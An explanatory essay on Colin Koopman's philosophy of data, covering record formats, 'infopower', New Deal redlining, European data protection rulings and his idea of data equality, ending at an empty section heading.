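# Colin Koopman on why privacy rights and data ethics are not enough

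## What does Koopman mean by the power of information?

Colin Koopman is a philosopher at the University of Oregon who writes about the politics of data, mainly in the books *How We Became Our Data* (2019) and *Data Equals* (2025). He argues that data systems exercise power over people through the categories used to record them, before any algorithm runs or anyone's privacy is harmed. He calls this power informational power, or "infopower". He therefore considers privacy rights and data ethics necessary but insufficient.

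The 2019 book is a genealogy, meaning a history of how something people now take for granted came about. Its first half tells three histories, which Koopman dates on his University of Oregon page, *Colin Koopman*: identification paperwork (about 1913 to 1933), the scientific psychology of personality (about 1917 to 1937) and the racialization of American property appraisal (about 1923 to 1934). All of this work was done on paper. Historians of new media usually start the information age in 1948, when the engineer Claude Shannon and the mathematician Norbert Wiener published their theories of communication. Koopman thinks clerks, psychologists and appraisers had already been turning people into data for decades by then.

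The birth certificate is the clearest example. Koopman recounts in *Information before information theory* (2019) that the US Census Bureau introduced a standard certificate in 1903, when states kept conflicting registers and used them only occasionally. Officials could not calculate infant mortality because nobody knew how many births there were. By 1933, every state was registering at least 90 percent of births. The form recorded the child's sex and the parents' race and occupation. It also tied each child to one fixed two-part name, which not everyone had at the time.

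Koopman makes a bolder claim about the history of personality testing. Smith, Forestal and colleagues discussed the book in a symposium on the website Syndicate, where the philosopher Daniel Smith highlighted the work of Gordon Allport, a psychologist who helped compile a list of 17,953 English words for traits. Smith takes Koopman to hold that, strictly speaking, people did not have "personalities" until psychologists began recording them in this way, and Koopman accepts the summary. The weaker claim that no one could sort people by their scores on a trait before those scores existed, whatever people were like before, would be enough for Koopman's purposes.

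### Formats, algorithms and fastening

A format, in Koopman's sense, specifies what a system can record about a person and how. It includes the fields on a form, the permitted answers, and rules such as one answer per box. Computer scientists call this a "data structure". An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a result from data already in some format. On a loan application, the box marked "annual income" is part of the format, while the formula that calculates a credit score from the answers is an algorithm. Writers on the politics of technology often use "algorithm" for both. Koopman (2021), in *The Political Theory of Data*, argues that this loose usage has obscured formats, which are half of the subject.

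Koopman bases the division into two halves on *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*, a 1976 textbook by the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth. Wirth held that the choice of data structure "profoundly influences" the algorithms a programmer can use. In his example, the right method for sorting numbers depends on whether they are stored in sequential files on a disk or in the machine's working memory. Formats come first in the practical sense that a procedure has nothing to work on until someone has decided what a record looks like. For the same reason, Koopman denies that raw data exists.

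Koopman also draws on Shannon, who defined the quantity of information as a measure of choice. If users are equally likely to pick any of the *n* options in a drop-down list, each answer carries log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A gender field with 2 options therefore carries 1 bit per answer, one with 3 options about 1.58 bits, and one with 30 about 4.91. A list with a single option carries none, since it leaves no choice. Answers carry less information when users favor some options over others. If nine users in ten pick the first of two options, each answer carries only about 0.47 bits on average.

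An answer that is missing from the list cannot enter the database. If the field is compulsory, a user whose gender is not listed must pick something else or abandon the form, so the system records a wrong entry or none. Shannon's measure of information, which counts bits, does not capture this loss. Two equally popular options yield one bit per answer whether they suit everybody or misdescribe a tenth of users, because the measure starts from a set of possible messages that somebody has already fixed. An engineer could reasonably take that set as given, but Koopman objects that political theorists who model democracy on communication, above all Jürgen Habermas, do the same. He does not conclude that a longer list is always better or that formatting is bad in itself, since only some formats do harm.

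Koopman uses the term "informational persons" for people who conduct part of their lives through recorded data and are partly made up of that data. In his view, a person's records are literally part of the person, and he rejects the idea that they merely describe someone who was complete without them. The metaphysics is open to dispute, but it is hard to deny the practical point that being undocumented is crippling only where everyone else has documents.

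Koopman calls what formats do to informational persons "fastening", a deliberate pun. A format ties people to its categories and also speeds up how others handle them. In *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics*, Koopman (2018) gives the example of an email address, which ties its owner into a network of obligations and makes those obligations much quicker to discharge. This speed helps explain why people cooperate. Americans were eager to enrol with the Social Security Board, and they now curate their online profiles without anyone forcing them.

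### Two arguments for the politics of formats

*The Political Theory of Data*, which appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022, contains two separate arguments that formats are political. Koopman calls one of them dependent. Algorithms are political and rely on formats, so the politics of algorithms already relies on formats. This argument is thin on its own, because algorithms also rely on electricity and nobody concludes that electricity is political. It needs Wirth's stronger point, that the structure of the data shapes which procedures are available and what they can deliver. A lender's formula can weigh race directly only if some column holds race. It may still weigh race indirectly, through rents or addresses, and that possibility matters a good deal.

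The independent argument does not involve algorithms. Koopman compares formats with pistols and nuclear reactors, which he thinks are political because they suit one kind of use so well and are useless for almost anything else. A two-option gender list is likewise good for assigning people one of two genders and for little else. His best illustration is the format of names. Most registration systems cannot take a name with two surnames in interchangeable order, a name with no surname, or a name that changes depending on who the person is with. They are built for one fixed legal name, so anyone who changes their name must correct dozens of records by hand. Koopman suggests adding up the hours that women spend on this at marriage or divorce and subtracting the hours that men spend.

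Koopman offers no count, but few readers will doubt that the burden falls more heavily on women. Part of the cause, as a critic could point out, is the custom that wives take their husbands' names. But how much work a name change takes depends on the format, which is repeated across dozens of bureaucracies. A system that let one person hold several linked names would remove most of that work without changing the custom. The example therefore shows that a format can distribute burdens unequally without any scoring or prediction. It does not show that formats do this independently of the society around them, but Koopman does not need it to.

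### Redlining, from the doorstep to the mortgage

Koopman's main case is redlining, the denial of mortgage credit based on neighbourhood and race. It involved two federal New Deal agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, refinanced mortgages close to default, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured new loans from private lenders.

In 1935 the FHA and the Works Progress Administration, a relief agency, issued a manual for surveying property in cities. Enumerators went door to door with its "Form B", which held up to 29 items about each dwelling. In Box N they entered a single code for the race of the household: 1 for "White", 2 for "Negro" or 3 for "Other". If any member of a household other than a servant was not white, the enumerator had to assign the whole household to that member's race. Five white people living with one Black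 relative were therefore coded as 2, but they would have been coded as 1 if the Black person was a servant. The survey assigned every home a single race, with no way to record a mixed home, and left out the residents' occupation and schooling.

Valuators did not have to repeat this work, since they could look up the racial make-up of an area in a table or on a map. The FHA's *Underwriting Manual* of 1938 explained how to use this information. Its valuation form included a rating of the location, and for one part of that rating the valuator had to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" were present nearby and predict whether they would move in. The answer was factored into the valuation. The method came from the private real estate trade. Frederick Babcock had proposed in a 1924 textbook that appraisers could quantify the effect of race and religion on house values, and about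 a decade later he was the FHA's chief underwriter. Once lenders, agents and buyers followed such valuations, prices tended to confirm them, which the sociologist Rose Helper described in 1969 as a self-fulfilling prophecy. No step required anyone to leak a record, which matters when considering what privacy law could have done.

Koopman describes formats as the technical starting points of all this. Economic historians have since gathered evidence that can be used to test how much the formats caused. The exclusion itself is not in doubt. UC Santa Barbara's *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US* summarizes a national study, published in *Nature* in 2026, which found that Black borrowers received 2 percent of FHA loans between 1935 and 1947, when Black people made up about 10 percent of the population.

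It is harder to say which records lay behind the exclusion. Since the 1980s many scholars have blamed a set of maps in which the HOLC coloured the riskiest neighbourhoods red. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They found that the FHA was already avoiding the neighbourhoods where most Black residents lived in 1935 and 1936, before the HOLC finished its maps of these cities in 1937 and 1938. Greensboro had about 1,300 Black homeowners, but the FHA insured only one loan to a Black borrower there. The HOLC, despite its maps, lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers in Greensboro and Peoria, and at more than twice their share in Baltimore.

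This partly supports Koopman, who based his case on the survey form rather than the famous maps. The FHA did draw heavily on property surveys, and it led the revision of their procedures in 1935. In January of that year it published a study of Peoria that used survey data on all 1,167 of the city's blocks to judge the risk of lending. But the same research shows that the survey data were not necessary. Baltimore had no data by block until 1940, yet the FHA was about as restrictive there as in Peoria and Greensboro. Fishback and colleagues suppose that its underwriters used rents or some other substitute. Peoria and Greensboro also had their surveys in 1934, before the manual that contained Form B. The Baltimore case shows that the FHA could do without Box N, but not that it could redline without formats, because it still had its own valuation procedures there.

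Deliberate policy explains much of the rest. Congress required the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans and didn't mention maps or race. The agency's officials decided that a neighbourhood open to racial change was unsound. Savings and loan managers held the same prejudices about property values, but they kept lending in areas the FHA refused, with adjusted down payments and terms. The FHA applied its rule precisely enough to insure loans in Morgan Park, a well-off, isolated Baltimore neighbourhood. A covenant reserved it for Black residents, so it faced no threat of racial transition, and 11 of its 26 Black homeowners had FHA loans by 1940.

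The federal categories on the HOLC maps seem to have recorded segregation more than they produced it. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, matched the maps of large northern cities to census returns and estimated that racial bias in drawing them explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the red zones. House prices were already about 9 percent lower just inside the red boundaries in 1930, at least five years before anyone drew them, and segregation had been rising in American cities since 1900. But even an accurate record of disadvantage can deepen it. Because the HOLC mapped only cities of more than 40,000 people, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, could compare graded neighbourhoods with similar ones that had no official grade. They found that by 1940 the lowest grade had cut property values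 and home ownership and raised the Black share of residents, and that the loss of value lasted until the early 1980s.

Researchers still dispute how the maps could have had this effect. Fishback, Rose and colleagues thought there was only extremely weak evidence that private lenders saw them, but Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026) argue in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners Loan Corporation Maps with Private Industry* that the HOLC's parent body did pass them on. Hynsjö and Perdoni conclude that institutional practices can amplify individual acts of discrimination by coordinating them. This is close to what Koopman means by fastening, and it is the version of his causal claim that the evidence best supports. Segregation was older than the forms and had other causes, but shared categories let many people act on their prejudices together and quickly.

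### Is it only prohibition on paper?

Koopman takes his historical method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, but he thinks that Foucault's concepts of power do not cover such cases. In Foucault's account, discipline works on individual bodies, which schools and prisons watch, examine and drill to make them fit a norm. Biopolitics works on populations, whose health and size governments regulate using statistics. Both involve paperwork, but as Koopman reads Foucault, the paperwork serves some further end, such as making prisoners obedient or a population healthy. Infopower works on the informational person through the format itself.

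The power of information must also differ from the oldest kind of power, the sovereign's power to forbid and permit. Koopman wrote in the 2019 book that a format extinguishes nobody, and that those who do not fit it may simply "try again or go [their] own way". The political theorist Jennifer Forestal found this too neat. She points out that in August 2020 the University of Virginia required students to test negative for the coronavirus before they returned to campus, but the website for ordering the test omitted some states, including New Jersey and Rhode Island. Students from those states could not comply. Until 2016, applicants using the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share, could not proceed without selecting "male" or "female". Forestal says these look like accidents of formatting but shut people out just as a prohibition would.

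Koopman grants that a compulsory choice between two genders somewhat resembles, on its face, a guard at a gate who admits only male heads of household. But he argues that the two kinds of power work differently. Sovereign power ultimately rests on physical force, such as the sword, the noose, or the armed police officer. Infopower works by specifying the form that data must take. He wants separate concepts so that scholars can study how the two combine, and he notes that redlining needed little physical force but a great deal of paperwork.

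The reply succeeds as an account of mechanisms and points to different remedies, since the fix for Virginia's website was a longer list of states, not the repeal of a ban. But it abandons part of the book's claim that infopower works without violence and without the logic of permission and prohibition. Only the part about violence still holds. The list in Virginia caused harm because a rule backed it, and a student in New Jersey could not proceed without taking the test.

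Forestal, who also thinks that Koopman relies too much on designers for resistance, follows Alexis de Tocqueville in proposing that formats appeal to democratic citizens because they level everyone, as on social media, where all profiles look much alike and no user can rise above the rest. Koopman replies with the example of housing appraisals, where the uniformity of the form made ranking possible. Because every dwelling had to have a race on file, appraisers could rank some neighbourhoods above others.

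## Why does Koopman think privacy rights and data ethics are not enough?

Koopman has publicly supported privacy law and data ethics for years. He uses "data ethics" to mean, roughly, the principles, training and design practices meant to make people who build data systems act responsibly. But he objects that privacy law and data ethics usually deal with what happens to data after someone has collected it, such as leaks, sharing and scoring. He calls that stage "downstream" and the design of formats "upstream".

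### His statements from 2014 to 2025

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. In a *New York Times* essay the following January, *The Age of ‘Infopolitics’* (2014), Koopman asked why so many people had shrugged this off, thinking they had nothing to hide. He thought they lacked the concepts to object. Nearly everyone can explain what is wrong with banning assemblies or profiling people by race, but most have only a vague sense that data surveillance wrongs them. Koopman backed the kind of surveillance reform that Senator Ron Wyden was proposing, and did not want it to wait for better concepts. He also hoped that thinking of people as informational persons would help to protect their individual rights.

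His next major statement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018. The firm, a consultancy to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had reportedly harvested the data of 50 million Facebook users. In *How Democracy Can Survive Big Data* (2018), also in the *Times*, Koopman blamed a habit of developing first and asking questions later, which he traced to a personality questionnaire of 1917. His remedy was "data ethics by design". According to the University of Oregon's *Data ethics needed to protect democracy, prof writes in op-ed*, this included new rules on personal privacy and algorithmic bias, and ethics teaching for high school and college students who might build such systems. He compared a promise by Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to protect users' data better to lashing a rope around a building's cracking foundation.

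Koopman distinguishes between upstream and downstream in *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, a 2019 interview for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. American regulators were then negotiating a record fine with Facebook for violating its users' privacy. Koopman called such regulation "important and needed" and said that the United States was well behind the European Union. But he expected future rules to focus on the consequences of recording people, while most regulatory discussion ignored the recording itself. He added that formatting people as data is "not itself immoral or unjust" but deserves scrutiny because it creates the conditions for later abuses.

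By 2023, when David Marchese interviewed him for the *New York Times Magazine* in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, Koopman was describing two ways to examine data systems. One was to ask how they restrict people's freedoms and rights. The other was to ask how they affect equality, since any system that people have to take part in can treat them unequally. Koopman considered equality as important as freedom, and easier to lose sight of.

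The publisher's summary of *Data Equals* (2025) goes a little further. It describes much debate about data as concerned with privacy, surveillance and liberty, but calls inequality an "even greater peril" to democracy. That wording may be promotional, and it still treats the loss of privacy as a peril. In a review of the book, *Becoming Data Equals* (2026), Marietjie Botes reports that Koopman ends by combining legal regulation, technical redesign and education, which is close to what he wanted in 2018. The record therefore supports the reading that he considers privacy rights and data ethics insufficient, not useless. His emphasis did change, because privacy rules and ethics made up most of his remedy in 2018, while by 2023 he was giving equal weight to a question that neither was designed to answer.

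### Inequality without a breach

Koopman's case against relying on privacy is spread over several interviews and books. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Nobody can breach a person's information privacy until someone has recorded that person as data.
2. Recording people can burden some of them more than others, even if no breach ever follows.
3. So a privacy right that everyone respects perfectly can leave the inequality in place.

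Koopman admits that the opening claim sounds like a tautology. It is true only of information privacy, since a neighbour can invade someone's privacy by looking through a bedroom window, without using a database. It also proves little by itself, just as the fact that every burglary presupposes ownership is no criticism of ownership. And the record and the breach can arise at the same time, as when a shop scans the faces of passers-by without asking them. Koopman can accept this, because the shop's system had a format for faces before anyone walked past, but "upstream" then has to refer to the design of the system, not just to what happens earlier to a particular person.

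Koopman's argument depends mainly on the claim about unequal burdens, which is well supported. Redlining didn't require a leaked record, and neither does the extra paperwork that women face when they change their names at marriage. Privacy rights would do even less for some people mentioned in the summary of *Data Equals*, who cannot get into the databases that confirm a right to work or to receive state assistance. A stronger right to keep information from the state would not help them, because they want the state to have a record of them.

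Even if a strong privacy law had stopped the enumerators of the 1930s from asking about race, underwriters could have managed without the answers, as they apparently did in Baltimore. A ban on recording race also works against equality, because exclusion continues but becomes harder to prove. Economic historians could measure segregation in the redlined areas only because the census had recorded race.

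Koopman's argument establishes only that inequality can arise without a privacy breach, and a single good case is enough for that. It does not show how much of today's inequality arises this way. Nor does it follow that the format has to change, since a law against discriminatory lending could have forbidden lenders from redlining without altering the survey form. The argument counts only against relying on privacy, and even then much depends on how broad a privacy right is. The conclusion follows if it is a right to control who sees one's information, but European data protection law gives people much more than that.

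### Can data protection law reach formats?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires organizations to keep data accurate and to collect no more than they need for their purpose, a rule known as data minimization. Two judgments from 2025 show that both rules can affect the design of a form.

In one of them, *Mousse*, customers buying French rail tickets online from SNCF Connect had to tick either "Monsieur" or "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021 because titles were customary in business correspondence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. It explained in *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) that a company can use its contract with a customer to justify collecting data only if the data are objectively indispensable to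 that contract, and a railway can carry passengers and write to them politely without knowing their gender.

SNCF Connect also pointed out that its night trains had carriages reserved for one gender. In the full judgment, the CJEU (2025) answered that the company could limit the question to customers who wanted to travel at night. It also told the French judges to check whether the title field created a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. France's highest administrative court then ruled that the company could offer the field but not require it (*SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, 2025).

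This case is awkward for Koopman's view that privacy law acts only after data has been recorded. The French authority had argued that customers who disliked the question could answer it and later object to the use of their answer. The CJEU held that this right to object was irrelevant to whether the company needed the data at all. It judged the recording itself, and the format changed as a result. A passenger who is neither a "Monsieur" nor a "Madame" no longer has to give a wrong answer to buy a ticket. But the change only made the question optional, and the French court did not order the company to add a third title.

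The other judgment, *Deldits*, concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary, whom the court called VP. Hungary granted VP asylum in 2014 on the basis of VP's transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and identified as male, but the asylum authority registered VP as female, and in 2022 it refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. The CJEU held in *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) that officials must judge an entry's accuracy by the purpose for which they collected the data. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would seem to refer to the gender in which VP lived. A state may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but it may never demand proof of surgery. It also cannot refuse a correction because its own law has no procedure for recognizing a change of gender.

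Under *Deldits*, a person can have an entry corrected, but it is less clear what happens when the problem is how the field is defined. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, describes a later Hungarian case that raised this problem. A woman relied on *Deldits* to seek a change to her entry under "sex" from male to female in the national register of personal data and addresses. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, refused. It reasoned that this register copies the entry from the register of births, which records sex at birth, so the entry was accurate for what it recorded. In its view, the GDPR does not oblige officials to add a new category or give an existing one a new meaning.

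Szabó, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union who advised the claimant's lawyer, thinks the decision violates EU law. He argues that the register exists to identify people in their present dealings, and that an entry which contradicts how a woman looks and lives makes her harder to identify. This seems closer to the purpose test in *Deldits* than the Kúria's reasoning does. But if the Kúria's view stands, whoever defines a field also decides what counts as an accurate entry, and the right of correction does not extend to the definition. As a fallback, Szabó suggests that Hungary could add another field. That may be the sensible solution, but it would change the register's format, and neither CJEU judgment clearly gives anyone a right to such a change.

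Koopman's 2019 remark that regulators ignore formats therefore needs qualifying, at least for Europe. Data protection law can stop a company from demanding an answer and can make an authority correct one. It does much less about inequality, because both rules depend on the purpose for which an organization holds the data. An underwriter who used rents to avoid Black neighbourhoods would have accurate data that were relevant to valuing property, and would probably satisfy both rules. A court could still object to the risk of discrimination, as the CJEU allowed in *Mousse*, but it would then be using a privacy statute to enforce equality. Neither judgment helps people whose data nobody has recorded.

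The process is also slow. Almost four years passed between the French authority's rejection of the complaint and the CJEU's judgment, and the case concerned only one box on one company's forms. The ruling does bind other national courts that face a similar question, so Mousse's effort matters beyond that company.

Some privacy scholars would object that Koopman is attacking too narrow an idea of privacy. In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), the legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that relationships and culture form people gradually, so the finished, independent individual that privacy is usually thought to shield does not exist. In her view, privacy gives people room to manage their boundaries and to change during this process, and protects them from companies and governments that try to make them "fixed, transparent, and predictable". She considers privacy a structural feature of democracy and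 wants regulation to preserve gaps in the systems that process information.

Cohen and Koopman both deny that there is a complete person standing behind the data, and the fixing that Cohen fears is much like what Koopman calls fastening. If Cohen is right about what privacy is, a law that protected it would also have to deal with formats. This weakens Koopman's argument as a criticism of privacy in general, though it remains a good one against laws that only ask people for their consent. But even Cohen's privacy is mainly freedom from surveillance, and a person can have plenty of that and still be unequal. Someone who cannot prove a right to work, for example, already lives in a gap in the system and would like to get out of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Data and Democracy* makes roughly the same distinction as Koopman. It presents the power of those who hold data as a challenge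 not only to privacy and autonomy but also to democracy, which it understands as equally shared power.

### What is wrong with data ethics?

Koopman's criticisms of data ethics are easy to confuse with one another, and he makes only one of them about ethics by name. In 2018 he complained that ethics comes too late, when engineers have already settled the design. This is an argument for more ethics earlier, and a fairly strong one if he is right about formats, since a category becomes hard to change once many organizations have built their records around it. Botes finds the same idea in *Data Equals*, where redesign means reworking the values already built into a database, for instance by asking whether it should make users select a race or a gender at all.

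In the 2023 interview, Koopman also complained that problems are corrected one at a time. He mentioned facial recognition software that misclassifies Black faces, and cases of bias in medical AI systems. The company responsible typically switches the system off and apologizes, and then the same kind of problem appears somewhere else. He called this "whack-a-mole" and wanted a broader regulatory framework instead. He was talking about bias in algorithms, so extending his complaint to data ethics as a whole is an inference. The inference is reasonable where ethics amounts to each company dealing with its own scandals, but a good ethics course or a professional code might be as general as any regulation.

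In the same interview, Koopman objected to how research on algorithmic fairness, the attempt to make an algorithm's decisions or errors fair across groups, is funded. In his view, much of it comes from institutes that large technology companies fund or helped to start. He asked readers to imagine oil companies paying for the leading research on energy policy. Applying this objection to data ethics is again an inference. The funding is a reason to check the research, but it does not show that any of it is wrong, and Koopman gave no example of a distorted finding. The funding may well influence which topics are studied, because a company has less to lose from research on how to correct its algorithm than from research on whether it should be collecting the data.

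None of this shows that ethics would fall short if it were introduced early, applied to everyone and received no company funding. To show that, Koopman needs the further point that decent people can build unequal systems. This follows from his account of formats, though he does not put it this way in the interviews. An engineer who follows every principle of good conduct may still design a form with room for only one surname because nobody in the office has two. Training would help some engineers notice the problem, but the people who do not fit the form would still have no say in it and no way to insist on a change.

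*Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue edited by the data scientist Ben Green, offers some evidence of how data ethics has worked in practice. The kind of teaching Koopman called for spread, and by 2021 a crowdsourced list of university courses on technology ethics had more than 300 entries. Statements of principle also multiplied, with an analysis of 36 prominent documents on AI principles counting 2 from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green nevertheless judged that technology ethics in practice was vague and toothless, concentrated on individual engineers, and gave way to companies' interests. He warned of "ethics-washing", in which a company adopts the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation without committing to act differently.

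The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, writing in the same issue, looks for a middle ground between ethics-washing and what she calls "ethics-bashing". Critics who have seen companies misuse ethics can end up dismissing it altogether. Koopman has not done this, and he could not do so consistently, because his claim that a format ought to treat people as equals is itself an ethical judgment. He objects to when and how companies do ethics and to who pays for it, not to moral argument about data.

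An editor of the blog Cyborgology raised a different worry in an April 2018 reply to Koopman's *Times* article. The editor agreed that the answer to the mishandling of data had to involve all of society, but asked who would do the work of changing cultural expectations and who would be responsible if it failed. Writers on technology already lectured people about their data "hygiene", and the editor expected parents to be blamed for what happened to their children's data. Teachers' courses were already full, so any new material would have to replace something. The editor argued that if everyone is equally responsible, the companies that profit from data can always blame users for not being careful enough. The editor proposed that scrutiny should increase in proportion to power, and that most of it should fall on those who want to use data.

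This is a fair criticism of the educational half of Koopman's proposal. Telling students to think about the systems they will one day build does not give anyone an enforceable duty, and a student who becomes a junior engineer may have little control over the design. The criticism is less fair to the proposal as a whole, because Koopman also called for regulation, and rules on privacy and bias do put duties on companies. His later emphasis on regulation partly answers the criticism, whether or not he had it in mind.

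Regulation does not easily avoid the weaknesses of ethics, however. Salomé Viljoen, another legal scholar in Green's collection, examines popular calls to replace ethics with law. She argues that people fight over the content of law just as they fight over ethics, and that existing law helped produce the crises that technology companies are now asked to solve. Redlining is an older example, since federal officials practised it under a statute that did not mention race.

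## What is data equality, and how does it differ from algorithmic fairness?

Laws and ethics codes can correct unequal formats only if somebody can tell which formats are unequal. Koopman's standard is "data equality", the demand that data systems treat people as equals in their formats as well as their algorithms. It rests on a broader ideal called democratic equality, under which people relate to one another as equals and nobody ranks above anybody else. This differs from equal shares of goods, because a society could pay everyone the same income and still expect some people to step off the pavement to let others pass.

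### Equality as a relation between people

According to the University of Oregon, *Data Equals* draws on three American thinkers: the philosopher John Dewey, the sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois and the contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that equality means each member of a community has an unhampered share in the results of what they do together. It does not make people interchangeable. Anderson's article *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argued that the point is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, and criticized philosophers who thought equality was about compensating people for bad luck. Goods still matter on her view, because people who are too poor or too badly educated cannot take part in public life as equals.

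In *The Political Theory of Data*, Koopman's one complaint about Anderson is that her account of redlining, like those of other political philosophers, deals only with what the FHA and other institutions did. He wants to examine the forms as well.

His model for doing so is Du Bois. *From Galton's Pride to Du Bois's Pursuit* (Koopman, 2023) compares Du Bois with Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who founded eugenics. At an exhibition in London in 1884, Galton measured 9,337 people in 17 ways and entered the results on printed forms. On another form, he asked families to describe their ancestors, because he believed that heredity explained most differences between people. Galton also developed the percentile rank, which places a person relative to everyone else measured. Because it ranks people against each other, half of a population always falls in the lower half, however much everyone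 improves.

Du Bois's questionnaires asked about people's social environment. For the Paris exposition of 1900, his team drew a bar chart showing that Black Americans were less illiterate than Romanians, Serbians or Russians and only slightly more illiterate than Hungarians. This was hard to reconcile with the theory that race fixed ability. In Georgia in 1904, Du Bois asked people how the police and courts treated them instead of relying on crime records. *Egalitarian Racial Datafication*, part of Koopman's web project Our Data, Our Selves, reports that 86 percent of the Black adults who replied described systemic injustice, while nearly all the white officials thought the courts were fair to Black people. No count of arrests could have revealed this disagreement. However, Du Bois had judged these Black respondents intelligent and reliable, so they may not have been typical, and a belief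 that courts are unfair is only indirect evidence that they are.

Koopman concludes that people can pursue equality "with" data, for instance by using statistics to prove discrimination, or "within" data, by designing records that do not reproduce a hierarchy. He calls equality within data a condition of pursuing equality with data. This is too strong, since historians have measured segregation using census categories that were not egalitarian.

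Koopman also argues that applying neutral rules to unequal conditions can only repeat the inequality. *Egalitarian Racial Datafication* supports this by citing the philosopher Naomi Zack, who says that institutional racism continues through "a kind of social inertia" unless someone takes specific measures against it. Again the claim goes slightly too far, since a neutral rule is an improvement when it replaces a discriminatory one. If the FHA had insured loans to Black and white buyers with the same finances on the same terms, the gap in home ownership would probably have narrowed, but it would not have closed, because Black families had less money to begin with.

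For such cases Koopman divides equal treatment into two parts. "Equitable entry" means that people come into the system on equal terms, and "fair processing" means that the system applies the same standard to everybody's data. This division resembles his earlier one between formats and algorithms but does not match it exactly. People can enter on unequal terms because the form has no place for what matters about them, or because they had fewer opportunities before they saw the form.

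### Two measures of fairness

Research on algorithmic fairness often begins by defining fairness mathematically. Under one common measure, equal approval rates, a lender is fair to two groups if it approves the same share of applicants from each. Under another, equal error rates, the lender is fair if it refuses the same share of people in each group who would repay a loan, and approves the same share of those who would default.

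These measures can conflict. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in group A and 60 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and make no errors in either group, but its approval rates would be 80 and 60 percent. To approve 70 in each group, it would have to refuse 10 people in group A who would repay and approve 10 in group B who would default. When groups repay at different rates, a lender can satisfy both measures only if it approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, which defeats the purpose of assessing applicants.

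In *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, Koopman said that the term "algorithmic fairness" had the right spirit, but that both words were too narrow. "Algorithm" leaves out the format of the data. Measures of fairness have to use the categories and outcomes already recorded, which may be poor. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot tell which refusals were errors. Koopman cites a similar problem noted by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. People who test predictive policing software for fairness often check it against the crime rate, which depends on where the police have chosen to look.

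"Fairness" leaves out what Koopman calls "openness of opportunity". A procedure can treat everyone alike even though they arrive with very different opportunities. Koopman wants a "reparative" approach that makes the playing field more equal while keeping the procedure fair. He does not think it is enough for a system to avoid making existing inequalities worse. He mentioned mortgage lending as an example but did not develop it.

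### An invented mortgage application

Suppose Nora and Sam have equal incomes and have always paid their bills on time. Each wants to buy a $300,000 house, and the lender requires a 20 percent deposit, or $60,000. Nora's family gives her the full deposit. Sam has saved $15,000 and has paid rent on time for ten years, but the application form has no field for rent. The lender applies the same rule to both, approving Nora and rejecting Sam.

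Fair processing changes nothing here, because the lender has already treated the two applications alike. It would matter if managers had been waiving the deposit for customers they knew. Ending that practice would be easy, but it would also remove the discretion a sympathetic manager might have used to help Sam.

A field for rent history would put 120 on-time rent payments on Sam's record. That alone would not get Sam a loan either, since the deposit rule would still apply. The lender would also have to change its algorithm, for example by accepting a 5 percent deposit from people with a long record of paying rent. Sam would then borrow 285,000 dollars, while Nora borrows 240,000. At 6 percent interest over 30 years, Sam would pay about 1,709 dollars a month and Nora about 1,439.

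The lender would take on more risk too. If the house lost a tenth of its value and Sam stopped paying, a sale would bring in at most 270,000 dollars, which is 15,000 less than the original loan. Nora's loan would still be covered. Rent history is good evidence that someone will make monthly payments, but a deposit also protects the lender if they stop. The missing field therefore hides something important about Sam, but the deposit rule is not arbitrary.

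The field would also disadvantage other renters. Tenants who had missed payments during an illness would have that on file, and those who paid a relative in cash would have no rent record to show. Lenders would also use the records to predict how other tenants would behave. Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that this is the point of producing data in a digital economy, and that producing it relates people to one another as members of populations. Sam's consent to sharing rent records would not settle whether the practice was fair to everyone else. The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* judges such relations by a standard close to Koopman's. It grants that data collection can take something valuable without payment or violate a person's dignity, but holds that these complaints miss important harms to society.

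A reparative rule could use a public fund to give 45,000 dollars to applicants whose families had been shut out of home ownership by redlining. If Sam qualified, Sam could pay the full deposit and borrow on the same terms as Nora, and the lender would not have to relax its rule. This fits Koopman's wish to combine repair with fair procedure. But taxpayers would have to provide 45,000 dollars for each applicant who qualified, and the fund would need records of family history or race to determine eligibility. Its administrators would also have to decide whether to help people whose parents were poor for other reasons. A rule meant to repair an injustice depends on why Nora's family had money and Sam's did not, which the example leaves open.

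### Does fairness research already study this?

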